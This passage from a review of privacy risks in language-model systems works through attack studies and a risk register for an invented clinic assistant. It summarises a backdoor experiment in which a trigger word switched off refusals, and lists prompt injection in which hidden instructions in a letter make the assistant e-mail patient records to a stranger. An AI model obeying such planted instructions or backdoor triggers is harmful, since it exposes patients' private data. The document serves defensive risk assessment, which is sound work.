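| Extraction | Seven models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters | Model size and family, prompt, repetition in the training data | 0 to 413 real e-mail addresses per run |
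| Backdoor | Four models with up to about 7 billion parameters | Model family and size | 86% to 95% success |

Both versions of membership inference test whether a document is in a retrieval store, not whether a model was trained on it. The similarity version compares the assistant's answer with the whole document. In the more direct masking version, somebody who already has a copy of Ana's letter blanks out words that are hard to guess, such as the drug and the dose, and asks the assistant to fill them in. If the letter is in the store, the retriever fetches it and the model can copy the missing words.

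Masking worked almost perfectly on most models. With GPT-4o-mini, the AUC rose from 0.90 with three masked words to 1.00 with fifteen. Conditions were favourable because the retriever found the target document whenever it was present. The weakest result, an AUC of 0.71 for a Mistral model, apparently came from how the model answered, since retrieval had worked there too.

Some of the smaller effects in the similarity tests may be noise. Six experiments include what should be the same baseline setting, yet its AUC ranges from 0.62 to 0.69. Changing the prompt style moved the AUC by only 0.05, and changing the embedding model moved it by 0.08. The data set mattered far more, with an AUC of 0.58 for one set of trivia questions and 0.90 for a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that they have no confidence intervals for these tests.

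Their extraction test is the most careful of the set. All seven models had trained on the Pile, a public corpus that includes e-mails from the energy company Enron, so the researchers could check every address and phone number against the training data. Each run consisted of 5,000 prompts. When given only an e-mail header with "From" and "To" left blank, the largest model, GPT-J, produced 374 real addresses per run. Prompting it with the opening words of real e-mails, which requires some knowledge of the training data, raised the address count only to 413 but raised the phone number count from 76 to 180.

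Within the Pythia family, whose members differ only in size, a model about nine times larger produced about 40 times as many real addresses (263 against 6). Over all 63 runs, the models revealed 0.2% of the addresses that occurred once in the training data and 26.9% of those that occurred at least 50 times. With one set of prompts, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like e-mail addresses, and the check against the training data showed that 27 of them were real. Even some of those could be guesses, because many Enron addresses follow the same pattern of first and last name, but a correct guess also exposes the person's address.

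The accuracy of attribute inference depended heavily on the attribute. On average, the models identified a writer's sex correctly 87% of the time and age 39% of the time, which is unsurprising because there are many more ages to choose from.

The backdoor test measured how often a made-up trigger word got a model to comply with a harmful request. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 400 harmful requests containing the trigger, paired with answers that complied, and 400 without it, paired with refusals. Success rates were 86% to 95%, which shows that it is easy to plant a behaviour. The test did not measure privacy, so the clinic can't use these rates to estimate how often a backdoor would reveal a patient's letter.

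### Do the results justify separate categories?

Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that the four attacks are sensitive to different factors and that safeguards should fit the main threat to each system. The advice is sensible, but their experiments only partly support it. The researchers used different models, data and measures for each attack and varied repetition only for extraction, so the results don't show whether membership inference would respond to repetition in the same way.

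Model size and architecture are the only conditions discussed for all four attacks, and for two of the attacks the evidence on size is thin. For masking, the AUC was 1.000 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.999 with a 70-billion-parameter one, so the larger model had no room to do better. The comparison for backdoors uses only two models, which also came from different developers' training runs. A proper test would run every attack against the same system while changing the same condition.

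Sensitivity would be a strange basis for categorizing attacks. It would separate the two versions of membership inference, because one works much better than the other. But a clinic doesn't need this distinction, because restricting which letters the retriever may fetch hampers both.

A better reason to separate threats is that they need different remedies, and the results help to show this. Removing repeated addresses from a corpus should sharply reduce what a model trained on it can reveal, but it does not protect a document store that anyone can query. Even attacks that share a name can need different remedies. Membership inference against a store originates when documents are loaded, although Makhlouf and colleagues' table lists training as one of its origins. The same attack on pre-training data is a different threat, and a much weaker one for a text that the model saw once, so it would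 be a serious error to cite the near-perfect masking results as evidence about training data.

### A record with five fields

The three disputed cases can be recorded in a table with fields for data location, origin, exploitation, the attacker's access, and what the attacker learns. Here the clinic fills in the table for its own system, and two of the cases need more than one row.

| Threat | Data location | Origin | Exploitation | Attacker's access | What is learned |
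|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a hosted model | Model's parameters | Pre-training on Ana's post | While the service answers prompts | Prompts only | Text of the post |
| Extraction from a downloaded model | Model's parameters | Pre-training on Ana's post | On the attacker's own computer | Parameters | Text of the post |
| Leak from the document store | Document store | Loading letters without their access rules | While the assistant answers | An ordinary staff account | Contents of a letter |
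| Backdoor that leaks the store | Document store | Fine-tuning on poisoned examples | While the assistant answers a query with the trigger | Control of fine-tuning, then prompts | Retrieved letters |
| Backdoor that traps letters | Fine-tuned model's parameters | Provider's changes to the model before release | After the clinic's fine-tuning | Parameters, before release and after fine-tuning | Letters used in fine-tuning |
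| Backdoor that switches off refusals | None | Fine-tuning on poisoned examples | While the assistant answers a query with the trigger | Control of fine-tuning data, then prompts | Nothing about a person |

The first two rows correspond to Wang and colleagues' two entries, which differ only in exploitation and access. The last row involves no personal data, so it moves to the security list. The access field also covers people who mean no harm, such as the receptionist, as long as whoever fills it in considers everyone who could see the data.

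The location field shows the clinic what to lock or delete, and the origin field shows who could have prevented the weakness. For the backdoor that leaks the store, the location and origin are different. Access rules on the store limit what any one query can reveal, but only a check on the model or its fine-tuning data can find the backdoor.

A record like this takes longer to fill in than a single label, and surveys often don't give enough detail for every field. If a survey doesn't state the attacker's access, leaving that field blank is better than inferring it from the name of the attack.

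### Testing whether two people file threats alike

A classification scheme is of little use if its results depend on who applies it. To check for this, two people can classify the same threats independently, using the same written definitions, and compare their answers. If they sort 20 threats into training, inference and deployment and agree on 14, their agreement rate is 70%.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Say that one person puts 10 threats under training, 6 under inference and 4 under deployment, while the other puts 8, 8 and 4. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have chosen training with probability 0.5 × 0.4, inference with probability 0.3 × 0.4, and deployment with probability 0.2 × 0.2. The sum is 0.36. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this:

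κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.34 / 0.64 ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the two people achieved slightly over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. This is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb, but rather poor for a checklist, since nearly one threat in three would move to another stage if a different colleague classified the threats.

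Twenty threats are also too few for a precise figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the scheme could be nearly useless or quite good. With 100 threats and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.4 to 0.7.

The six disagreements are more informative than the score. If one person filed extraction under training and the other filed it under inference, they probably understood the attack equally well but answered different questions about it. Separate fields for origin and exploitation would remove that disagreement. If they disagreed about where a document store belongs, the definition of deployment needs rewriting. After the change, they should file a new set of threats, because they will remember discussing the old ones. They should then calculate kappa separately for each field.

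Two people can also agree perfectly on a field because every entry in it is the same. If both copied the exploitation row from Makhlouf and colleagues' table, each would write "inference" four times. Observed and chance agreement would both be 1, and the formula would give 0 divided by 0.

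## Checking what a classification leaves out

Two people can agree on how to classify every threat on a list and still both miss a threat that isn't on it. Survey authors look for such omissions by marking which topics earlier surveys cover, counting papers by stage, or counting papers by kind of incident. With any of these methods, the authors' choice of topics, papers or categories can itself create a gap.

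### Tables that compare surveys

In the 2024 version of their survey, Wang and colleagues compare their work with 11 earlier surveys in a table of ticks and crosses. The columns cover threat models, the five scenarios, privacy and security risks with their countermeasures, and the extra topics of federated learning, unlearning and watermarking. Only their own survey has a tick in every column.

That result was inevitable, because the columns follow the plan of Wang and colleagues' own survey. All 11 earlier surveys have a cross in two columns, threat models and agents. Other columns would have changed the result. A column for the provider's chat logs, for example, would have put a cross in Wang and colleagues' row, since none of their scenarios covers logs.

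Single columns are more informative than complete rows. The agents column is good evidence that surveys up to mid-2024 neglected agents, and only one of the 11 surveys has a tick for RAG. But the individual marks need checking. Neel and Chang's survey has ticks for security risks and defences, although security was not one of its five topics. Yan and colleagues' survey has a cross for agents, but both De Maio and colleagues and Lahjouji and Colaco describe it as covering them. These later papers probably cite an expanded version, which would mean the cross was right when Wang and colleagues made it but is now out of date.

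Wang and colleagues' own row has ticks for fine-tuning and for privacy, but their chapter on fine-tuning leaves privacy out. The table can't show this gap because it lists stages and kinds of risk in separate columns. A grid with stages down the side and kinds of risk across the top would have shown it as an empty cell.

Lahjouji and Colaco's table of June 2026 is better in one respect, because it distinguishes a dedicated treatment of a topic from a discussion within another topic. They compare five earlier works with their own survey on nine points, which they again chose themselves. The earlier works have 18 "absent" marks out of 45, and their own survey has none. One point is whether a survey organises its material by data source, so a survey could discuss every source and still fail. The table has no point for memorisation in stand-alone models, which Lahjouji and Colaco exclude, or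 for what providers do with conversations, and Mireshghallah and Li would do well on both.

Lahjouji and Colaco's other tables are more useful for finding gaps because they compare risks with protections, and benchmarks with the data sources they test. An empty cell in these tables shows a risk that a protection doesn't address or a data source that a benchmark doesn't test, rather than a topic that another survey left out. The two main gaps they report are weak protection against compositional leakage and inference across sessions, and the lack of a benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy. They recommend information-flow control because of the first gap.

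The clinic's assistant shows why the missing benchmark matters. Suppose the clinic tests the document store, the assistant's memory and its e-mail tool separately, and all three pass. The assistant might still look up Ana's appointment in a database, save it to memory, and mention the department in an e-mail a week later. Only a test that follows the information from one source to the next would catch this. The claim that no such benchmark exists is also better than a complete row of ticks, because a critic could easily refute it by naming just one.

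Authors also claim in words that a gap exists, often by saying that nobody has covered a subject before. Shanmugarasa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could find no earlier survey of privacy in deployment and user interaction. But their next paragraph cites a 2024 overview of prompt privacy by Edemacu and Wu, and Yan and colleagues had already covered the secrets that users type. De Maio and colleagues write that no existing survey systematically analyses emerging weaknesses across the whole life cycle, but they compared only four surveys, and Wang and colleagues' five scenarios had been public for more than a year.

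In *Lifecycle Analysis of Security, Privacy, and Governance in Large Language Models*, Pribisalić and Martinčić-Ipšić make the more careful claim that a unified view linking a model's architecture, attacks and governance "remains limited". Several surveys now cover the whole life cycle, but few include much about governance.

### Counting papers by stage

De Maio and colleagues reviewed 66 papers and report 39 on inference, 18 on training and 10 on deployment, which add up to 67. A recount of the works they cite for each threat gives the same three figures and shows that the GPT-2 extraction study is counted twice, under both training and inference.

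The recount also shows that "privacy" in the last column covers papers on gradient leakage, memorisation, model inversion and membership inference, as well as general reviews of privacy.

| Stage | Papers | Largest topics | Papers on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 39 | Misuse (18), hallucinations (10) | 3 |
| Training | 18 | Model collapse (6), gradient leakage (6) | 8 |
| Deployment | 10 | Insecure interfaces (6), dependency risks (3) | 1 |

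For privacy, the order of the first two stages is reversed. Inference leads overall because it includes misuse, such as propaganda and phishing, and hallucinations, which are false statements by a model. The 39 papers are therefore not evidence that researchers have concentrated on privacy at inference.

Even the privacy column doesn't measure how much research exists. De Maio and colleagues examined eight threats in depth and briefly summarized the other nine, with one or a few references each. Membership inference therefore counts as one paper, although that paper reviews many others. Gradient leakage counts as six because it was among the eight. The counts depend on how many papers De Maio and colleagues chose to cite for each threat, so they can't establish the survey's finding that deployment is the least studied stage, though it may be true.

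The choice of the eight matters for the same reason, and De Maio and colleagues word their selection rule in two ways. According to the abstract, they give priority to threats that are absent from at least three of the four surveys they compare. According to the method section, they give full treatment to any threat that fewer than three of the surveys cover. The two rules differ for a threat that exactly two surveys cover:

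| Surveys covering the threat | Treatment under the abstract's rule | Treatment under the method section's rule |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Full | Full |
| Two | Brief | Full |
| Three or four | Brief | Brief |

The method section is probably the better guide, because it also states the rule in reverse, saying that threats covered by at least three surveys get a brief review. A reader can confirm this by finding a threat with exactly two marks in the paper's coverage table and checking whether it is one of the eight. The paper's prose doesn't settle the matter, because it calls membership inference "moderately covered" and treats it briefly. That fits both rules if "moderately" means three surveys, but fits only the abstract's rule if it means two.

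Under either rule, "underexplored" means only that a threat is missing from most of the four surveys De Maio and colleagues used. Gradient leakage qualified even though Li and colleagues had listed it in 2023. So did dependency risks, which include poisoned documents in a RAG store, even though Wang and colleagues had given RAG its own scenario in 2024. If De Maio and colleagues had used four other surveys, their list of emerging threats might well have been different.

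### Counting papers by incident

Mireshghallah and Li worked on a much larger scale, collecting papers published from 2016 to 2025 at eight conferences. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to select those on privacy in modern AI, which left 1,322, and then to assign each paper to one of their five incident types. The table below converts their reported percentages to numbers of papers. The last column gives the average number of papers of each type in a random sample of 50.

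| Incident type | Share | Papers | Average in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | 48.4% | 640 | 24.2 |
| Direct chat leakage | 43.6% | 576 | 21.8 |
| Attribute inference | 5.8% | 77 | 2.9 |
| Chat and context leakage through inputs and outputs | 2.0% | 26 | 1.0 |
| Attribute aggregation | 0.2% | 3 | 0.1 |

The percentages are rounded, so some of these counts could be off by one. The total for aggregation is therefore two or three papers in ten years.

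#### Why chat leakage looks well studied

The 576 papers in the second row cover leaked conversations as well as federated learning, homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation (in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data), protected hardware, and running models on the user's own device. Mireshghallah and Li include these technologies because they could, in principle, keep users' conversations away from the provider.

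The filter also accepted papers on deep learning in general, not just language models, so a paper on how five hospitals can jointly train a model to read X-rays would probably count as research on chat leakage, though it involves no chats.

Mireshghallah and Li attribute the size of the two largest categories to the research communities around technologies such as federated learning and encrypted computation, but they don't say how many papers each technology accounts for. Suppose, for illustration, that four fifths of the 576 papers on chat leakage concern such technologies. If these papers had a separate category, chat leakage would fall to about 115 papers, or 9% of the total. They could also all be filed under training data leakage, since federated learning was originally designed to keep training data where it is, and that category would then rise to 83%.

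The split between the two largest categories therefore depends heavily on a decision about how to classify papers. Moving papers from one to the other leaves their combined share at 92%, so this objection doesn't affect the main conclusion that the other three types of incident get little attention at these conferences.

#### What a check of 50 papers can detect

To test the labels, Mireshghallah and Li compared GPT-4.1's choices with a person's on 50 papers and found 96% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. These are good results for the two large categories, which would make up about 46 of the 50 papers. But a sample of this size has roughly a 90% chance of containing no papers on aggregation, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-4.1 can recognise one.

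Even rare mistakes in the large categories could distort the counts for the small ones. If 2% of the 1,216 papers in the two largest categories belonged under context leakage, that category would grow from 26 papers to about 50. It would still be small, but its reported share of 2.0% would be only about half the correct figure. A better check would sample a fixed number of papers from each category and search the large categories for words such as "agent" and "retrieval" to find papers that GPT-4.1 had misplaced.

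Mireshghallah and Li also tested the filter that selected the 1,322 papers on 50 papers from each group of conferences. It was right every time for the security and language conferences and 96% of the time for the machine learning conferences. So the selection is probably sound, and the labels for the rare categories are the weaker part of the analysis.

#### Which research the count misses

The eight conferences are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS for security; ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS for machine learning; and ACL and EMNLP for language processing. The most surprising omission is the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. The list also leaves out NDSS, another leading security conference; CHI and SOUPS, which publish studies of how people use technology and understand its risks; and FAccT, which covers the social effects of algorithms. It includes no computer vision conferences,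 a likely place for work on identifying where photographs were taken, and no database conferences or law journals.

These omissions probably affect the smaller categories most. Mireshghallah and Li discuss research on human behaviour at length when they propose solutions, but much of that research appears outside the eight conferences.

The choice of conferences affects the overall share of papers in the three smaller categories. These categories make up 4.4% of the papers at the machine learning conferences, 13.4% at the security conferences and 20% at the language conferences. The overall share is 8%, so the machine learning conferences must have accounted for between about 60% and 77% of all the papers. If each group of conferences counted equally, the overall share would be 12.6%.

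The ten-year window also lowers the shares. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and before then few people had agents or chatbots with memory to study. A total for 2016 to 2025 therefore can't show how much attention context leakage gets now. The shares for 2024 and 2025 alone would be more useful to someone deciding what to research next.

### Few papers, little harm or no category

A small number of papers on a risk may mean that researchers have neglected a serious problem, that the risk is minor, or that the remedy is so well known that nobody needs to write about it. The receptionist who comes across Ana's letter is an example of the last case, since ordinary access rules would stop her.

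The existence of many papers on a risk doesn't prove that the risk causes great harm. Researchers have studied membership inference for years partly because they can easily test it on public models, whereas they can't experiment with a court order or a bankruptcy.

A missing category is a separate problem. If a list has no category for an incident, a reader who works through the list will overlook that incident, no matter how many papers discuss it or how many people it harmed. The table compares four risks on all of these points.

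| Risk | Amount of research | Evidence of harm | Place in classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of a text that occurred once in pre-training | Large | Weak | In almost every survey |
| Gathering public facts about a stranger | Two or three papers at the eight conferences | Cheap and accurate in tests, with anecdotes of misuse | In a few surveys |
| Reading encrypted chats from packet sizes and timing | Small | Research demonstrations | In a few surveys |
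| A provider's sale of its users' chats | Hardly any technical research | One large sale awaiting court approval | No entry of its own |

The second row has the strongest case for more research, because the method works and few papers have studied it. The third could become more serious, but there is little evidence so far that anyone uses the method outside the laboratory. More machine learning papers would do little to help with the last row, because the people affected need contracts, courts and regulators.

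Evidence of harm also has gaps. People who profile strangers don't report it, and their victims may never find out. Mireshghallah and Li warn that studies of actual use are incomplete because people sometimes hide their use of AI. Data breaches are easier to count because companies often have to disclose them. A list based only on known incidents would overrepresent breaches relative to profiling, much as a list based on papers overrepresents attacks that are easy to measure.

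### Gaps that several surveys name

Surveys that classify privacy risks differently still agree on some of what is missing. De Maio and colleagues end with a list of neglected areas, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang end with a research agenda. Four of their concerns overlap with those of other surveys, and work from 2026 has partly addressed all four.

| Gap | Surveys that name it | Work from 2026 | What is still missing |
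|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of agents on long, realistic tasks | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang; Lahjouji and Colaco | The joint test by the Singaporean and South Korean safety institutes | A single privacy policy across all data sources |
| Weaknesses that combine across parts of a system, stages or sessions | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang; De Maio and colleagues; Lahjouji and Colaco | The audit of what five chatbots remember | Proven ways to prevent such leaks |
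| Protection of retrieved documents | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang; De Maio and colleagues | Makhlouf and colleagues' membership tests, and *RAGLeak* | Standard defences |
| Evidence from real use | Mireshghallah and Li; De Maio and colleagues | The study of donated ChatGPT histories | Data on real attacks |

The joint test comes closest to filling the gap it addresses. But each task had its own criteria, so the test didn't apply one policy to everything an agent could reach. Its scores also depended heavily on the test system, so the standard benchmarks that De Maio and colleagues call for are still needed.

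The newer work on document stores mostly demonstrates attacks and doesn't provide the standard defence that De Maio and colleagues found to be missing. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose retrieval that tracks each document's source. This would help the clinic distrust a planted referral letter but wouldn't stop a receptionist from reading a genuine one.

The donated chat histories show what people disclose, but not who later misuses it. De Maio and colleagues want data on real attacks, which providers are in the best position to collect. But Mireshghallah and Li point out that to detect abuse, a provider has to keep and examine conversations, which is itself a risk to the people who wrote them.

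When several surveys name the same gap, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors read one another. Lahjouji and Colaco cite Mireshghallah and Li as sharing their view of agents, and De Maio and colleagues chose their topics by comparing earlier surveys. A gap that only one survey stresses can also be important. Mireshghallah and Li emphasize, more than the other surveys do, how little research there is on gathering facts about strangers. Within a year, *Profiling for Pennies* and Lermen and colleagues had tested methods for doing this, though both studies devote much more space to how well the methods work than to how to stop them.

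New research quickly fills some of the gaps that surveys report. *A survey on large language model (LLM) security and privacy* (Yao and colleagues, 2024), one of the four surveys that De Maio and colleagues compared, found that research on stealing a model's parameters was limited and often theoretical. De Maio and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues then extracted a complete layer from two OpenAI models for less than $20 and estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model, and the loss falls on a company rather than a person like Ana. Still, anyone who repeats a gap reported in a 2024 survey should first search for newer work using the attack's name.

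The lack of shared definitions has proved harder to fix. De Maio and colleagues complain that inconsistent terms lead to duplicated work and make results hard to compare, and they call for a standard vocabulary. Yet they responded to the disorder by proposing their own classification, as Wang and colleagues had done before them. Another classification helps only if it comes with an explanation of how its categories correspond to the existing ones, and few surveys provide one.

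## Building a list of privacy risks for one system

The surveys use different terms, but an organisation that needs a list of risks now can start by writing down what could go wrong in its own system. It can then check the surveys for risks it missed.

In this invented example, Ana's clinic has given its 40 staff, but not its patients, an assistant that runs on an outside provider's model. The clinic has fine-tuned the model on 20,000 patient letters. The assistant retrieves passages from patients' records, stores information about its users and their earlier requests, and can send e-mail.

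### Drawing the system

The clinic begins with a drawing that has a box for every data store and an arrow for every movement of data. The model is only one of the seven boxes. In *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe's data protection committee, Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) recommend assessing the model and the system around it separately.

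| Store | What it holds | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | Half-prepared letters, error logs, backups | The clinic's IT staff, a contractor |
| Fine-tuning set | 20,000 letters | IT staff, the contractor, the provider |
| Fine-tuned model | Whatever it has memorised from the letters | All 40 staff through its answers, the provider through its parameters |
| Records index | Passages from records, with embeddings | Anyone whose question fetches them, IT staff |
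| Assistant's memory | Facts saved from earlier requests, some about patients | The user, anyone who shares the login, the provider |
| Provider's cache and logs | Questions, retrieved passages, answers | The provider's engineers and reviewers, a thief, a court |
| Mailboxes | Messages that the assistant has sent | Recipients, and anyone they forward a message to |

One chain of arrows runs from the patient letters through the working files and the fine-tuning set to the model. Another starts with a receptionist's question, adds passages from the records and the memory, passes through the model and ends on a screen or in an e-mail, with a copy left in the provider's logs. The clinic draws a dotted arrow from those logs to the provider's next model and erases it only after checking the contract.

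Working files are the easiest part of a system to overlook. *SoK: Privacy-aware LLM in Healthcare* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews threats in three phases (data preparation, fine-tuning and inference), with close attention to insiders in each. For example, nurses export records through informal channels for a shift handover. Engineers leave names in files to make errors easier to trace, and failed jobs leave copies behind. During inference, a cache holds intermediate results so that the model can continue a conversation without reprocessing all of it. An engineer who inspects the machine's memory to fix a fault may be able to recover a whole conversation from the cache.

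### Writing the risks

Each entry should name the data, the route it takes and the person who ends up with it. "Prompt injection" alone is a poor entry because the clinic could never tell whether it had dealt with the risk. Like the record form for disputed attacks, the table lists the stage where each risk originates separately from the stage where the data is exposed.

| No. | Risk | Origin | Exposure | Type |
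|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A contractor reads patients' names in the working files | Preparation | Preparation | Insider access |
| 2 | The model writes out part of a patient's letter | Fine-tuning | Answering | Extraction |
| 3 | Someone works out that a patient's letter was in the fine-tuning set | Fine-tuning | Answering | Membership inference |
| 4 | A trigger phrase makes the model output records | Fine-tuning | Answering | Backdoor |
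| 5 | A receptionist's question fetches a record she may not open | Loading records | Answering | Excessive access |
| 6 | Instructions hidden in an incoming letter make the assistant e-mail records to a stranger | Loading records | Sending e-mail | Prompt injection |
| 7 | The assistant e-mails a diagnosis to the wrong person | Sending e-mail | Sending e-mail | Accidental disclosure |
| 8 | The memory carries one patient's details into a letter about another | Saving to memory | A later session | Accidental disclosure |
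| 9 | The provider's reviewers, a thief or a court read logged conversations | Record-keeping | Record-keeping | Provider access |
| 10 | The provider trains its next model on the conversations | Record-keeping | Use of the next model | Reuse |
| 11 | An employee has the assistant deduce something that a patient never disclosed | Answering | Answering | Attribute inference |
| 12 | A patient has a letter deleted, but copies remain | Copying between stores | After the request | Loss of control |

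### Checking the list against three surveys

The clinic now compares its list with a survey of each kind: De Maio and colleagues for the three stages, Yan and colleagues for types of attack, and Mireshghallah and Li for incidents. "Found" means the survey names the risk clearly enough for a reader to look for it. A general heading such as "privacy" doesn't count.

| Risk | De Maio and colleagues | Yan and colleagues, 2024 | Mireshghallah and Li |
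|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working files | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 2. Extraction | Found | Found | Found |
| 3. Membership inference | Found | Found | Partly |
| 4. Backdoor | Found | Found | Found |
| 5. Forbidden record | Missed | Missed | Partly |
| 6. Hidden instructions | Found | Missed | Found |
| 7. Wrong recipient | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 8. Memory | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 9. Provider's logs | Missed | Partly | Found |
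| 10. Training on chats | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 11. Deduction | Partly | Found | Found |
| 12. Surviving copies | Missed | Missed | Partly |

A clinic that relied on either of the first two surveys alone would have missed seven of the twelve risks. The third survey does much better, but the comparison favours it. The clinic wrote its list by following data to the people who see it, as Mireshghallah and Li do. A list that began with techniques would have suited Yan and colleagues better. The journal version of their survey, *On protecting the data privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs) and LLM agents* (2025), adds agents to its title, so it may do better on risks 6 to 8.

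The clinic would have missed the working files even if it had combined all three. It learns of them from the survey by Tahera and colleagues, in which the first phase covers raw records before training. An organisation therefore has good reason to add a survey from its own field to the general ones.

The comparison also reveals risks that the clinic hadn't thought of. De Maio and colleagues list hallucinations mainly as a reliability problem. Barberá and Popa-Fabre count false statements about a person as a privacy risk too, citing a German journalist whom a chatbot accused of crimes he had only reported on. The clinic therefore adds risk 13: the assistant attributes an illness to a patient who doesn't have it, and the error enters a letter.

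Gradient leakage is also on the three-stage list, but the clinic rules it out because it trains its model alone. The clinic should record the excluded risk and the reason, since that reason would no longer hold if the clinic joined a hospital network's shared training.

### What the two stage-by-stage guides add

For each phase, Tahera and colleagues link weaknesses to defences, the limits of those defences, and recommendations. For preparation, they recommend masking identifiers before any other processing, removing names from logs automatically, and checking incoming records for tampering. For inference, they recommend setting caches to expire automatically and logging as little as possible.

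They also explain why deleting names isn't enough. A rare illness together with an age and a district may identify a patient, so everyone in Ana's village might recognise a letter as hers even with her name removed. To reduce this risk, hospitals sometimes shorten postcodes or merge rare diagnoses into broader groups.

The review's chapter on fine-tuning is less useful to this clinic because it covers only federated learning. The reason given is that the law and hospital policies rarely let institutions pool raw records, which is a fair point about hospital networks but doesn't apply to a single clinic with its own letters. The review also has little on agents, so the clinic needs other sources for e-mail risks.

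Barberá and Popa-Fabre start from the rights of the people whose data is processed. Their legal basis is Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. It gives people the right to learn what an organisation does with their data, to have errors corrected and to object. Risk 12 is hard to spot without this approach, because it can arise without anyone new seeing private information. Ana has asked the clinic to delete a letter, and the clinic can't say whether it has.

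Patients gave the clinic their details so that it could treat them, so the treaty's principle of purpose limitation raises the question of whether the clinic was entitled to train a model on the letters at all. Organisations that Barberá and Popa-Fabre interviewed found their legal grounds for reusing data harder to defend as the new use moved away from the original one. The possible lack of legal grounds for training is risk 14, and it exists even if the model never reveals anything from the letters.

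Their report gives two different lists of five life-cycle stages. System integration shares a stage with fine-tuning in one list and has its own in the other. The clinic can use either list, as long as it ties each stage to events it can date.

### Judging severity

In the same interviews, few organisations had a structured way to estimate how likely or serious a privacy harm was, and some went straight from naming a risk to choosing a remedy. Barberá and Popa-Fabre warn that their sample was less representative than they wanted, but skipping that estimate is tempting. A risk's inclusion in a survey doesn't show how likely it is or how much harm it would do.

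The clinic can rate each risk by how much it would hurt one patient, how many patients it could affect, and how much skill or bad luck it requires. Risk 5 rates high on the last point because any of the 40 staff could cause it without skill or unusual bad luck. Risk 9 is less likely in any week, but one breach could expose months of conversations. Risk 3 is far more serious in a clinic that treats one disease than in a general practice.

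Risks 5, 6 and 7 come first because they involve whole records and the assistant can already do everything they require. Risk 2 comes next until the clinic has tested it, because models are prone to memorising small fine-tuning sets. This order is a judgement, and a test could change it.

### A test for each risk

Several of the risks don't require testing the model. For the provider's logs, the clinic has to read the contract and ask for evidence that the logs are deleted. For each risk, the table gives a first test, a main safeguard and a person responsible.

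| Risk | Test | Main safeguard | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working files | Search them for the names of 50 patients | Mask names first, delete the files afterwards | Head of IT |
| 2. Extraction | Plant invented letters and try to get them out | Remove repeated text, private training | Whoever commissioned the fine-tuning |
| 3. Membership inference | Compare scores for letters in the set and similar letters left out | Private training | Whoever commissioned the fine-tuning |
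| 4. Backdoor | Compare with the original model, check where files came from | Trusted sources, limits on what the assistant can fetch | Head of IT, with the contractor |
| 5. Forbidden record | Log in under each role and ask for records closed to it | Access rules on retrieval | Records manager |
| 6. Hidden instructions | Put harmless instructions in test letters | Fixed list of recipients | Head of IT |
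| 7. Wrong recipient | Run realistic tasks and read every message sent | Fixed list of recipients, approval by a person | Practice manager |
| 8. Memory | Mention an invented patient, then look for her in later sessions | Keep patients' details out of memory | Practice manager |
| 9. Provider's logs | Read the contract, request proof of deletion | Short retention | Data protection officer, named contact at the provider |
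| 10. Training on chats | Check the contract and account settings | A ban on training in the contract | Data protection officer |
| 11. Deduction | Ask for sensitive guesses about invented patients, review look-ups | Rules on permitted uses, with checks | Practice manager |
| 12. Surviving copies | Delete an invented patient and search every store | A map of all copies | Data protection officer |
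| 13. False statements | Compare answers with the records | Show the source passage, have a clinician check it | Clinician who signs the letter |
| 14. New purpose | Legal review before training | Invented letters instead of real ones | Data protection officer |

*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) describes one test for risk 2. The tester hides a sentence containing a secret code in the fine-tuning data, then gives the model the sentence's opening words and collects 1,000 different continuations. In a stricter version, the model has to supply only the last character of the code. Without differential privacy, a fully fine-tuned model reproduced the entire sentence.

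The planted sentence made up 0.25% of that study's data. In a set of 20,000 letters, that would be 50 copies, and a test with that many would show little about the risk to a patient who appears in one letter. The clinic should plant different invented sentences once, 5 times and 50 times and report the results separately. In the stricter version, it also needs to allow for lucky guesses, because if the code ends in a digit, a model that has memorised nothing will still guess that digit correctly about one time in ten.

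The clinic also has to write a few end-to-end tests itself, since Lahjouji and Colaco found no ready-made benchmark for end-to-end testing. It can invent a patient, add her to the records, use the assistant normally for a week, and then search the assistant's memory, the mailboxes and the clinic's logs for her details.

### What 3,000 clean queries prove

Suppose the clinic tests risk 5 with 3,000 independent queries and finds no leak. The leak rate need not be zero. If each query leaks with probability p, the probability of seeing no leak in n queries is

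(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, the limit is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A higher leak rate would probably have produced at least one leak in the test. A limit of 0.01% would take 30,000 queries without a leak. If the clinic had found a single leak in its 3,000 queries, the limit would have risen to about 0.16%.

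Even a leak rate of 0.1% may be too high. If the 40 staff ask a total of 1,000 questions a day, the system could leak once a day even though the test found no leaks.

The limit also applies only to queries like the ones in the test, and several things can make it misleading:

- *Repetition.* If the 3,000 queries are 30 questions in 100 wordings each, they aren't independent. In the worst case they count as 30 queries, and the limit is about 10%.
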